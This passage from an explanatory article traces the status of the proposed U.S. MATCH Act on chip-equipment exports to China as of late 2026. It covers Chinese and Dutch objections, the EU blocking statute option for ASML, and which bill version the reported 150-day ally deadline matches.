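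The MATCH Act was still under consideration seven weeks later. On November 25, 快科技, a Chinese technology news site, relayed a Digitimes report that supporters planned to attach it to the defence bill and that the wording could still change. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* still called it a proposed measure. It was therefore almost certainly not law at the start of December 2026, and the deadlines for BIS and the allies had not started.

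### Objections from China and the Netherlands

Soon after news of the Senate package broke, Beijing denounced the American curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's commerce ministry had made much the same argument in April against a House committee bill that might never have reached a vote. A place in the defence bill made the curbs a more serious threat, because Congress treats that bill as something it has to pass.

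Digitimes reported that Dutch members of parliament had backed their government's opposition to the bill and urged it to resist. They argued that the act would badly damage ASML and the Dutch economy, and that the Netherlands should defend its right to make its own policy. The report does not mention a formal motion or vote, so it is unclear how many members agreed or whether the government has any new obligation.

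Some of the members also called for protection at the European level, which would go further than Sjoerdsma had been willing to go in June. One option is the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws that the EU has listed. Adding the MATCH Act to that list would carry risks as well as benefits for ASML. The company could face American penalties for repairing a scanner at a SMIC plant and European ones for refusing to repair it because of the American law. Threatening to list the act might help Dutch negotiators more than listing it would help ASML.

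In October, IO+ cited the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* as saying that ASML risked being squeezed between the United States and China. European protection would add a third government's demands to theirs.

### Which version gives allies 150 days?

EconoTimes wrote on November 27 that the MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls. That figure matches the April 2 bill and S. 4281, but not the April 20 substitute or the June amendment.

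The 150-day figure could still be right for the defence bill. If the manager's amendment reproduces S. 4281, the original Senate bill, allies would have 150 days, and the bill's other provisions would probably return too, including the controls on cryogenic etch and the policy of refusing servicing licences. If the senators adopted the House committee's approach, the figure is seven months out of date. Readers cannot tell which is true from a news report that gives the figure without naming a bill.

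Descriptions of what ASML would lose have the same problem. IO+ summarised the bill as barring the company from selling or servicing chip machines in China. For immersion scanners, that nearly matches S. 4281, under which officials would refuse licences for both sales and servicing. It overstates Baumgartner's June text, which would let officials approve repairs. Neither version puts dry DUV machines under the countrywide limit.
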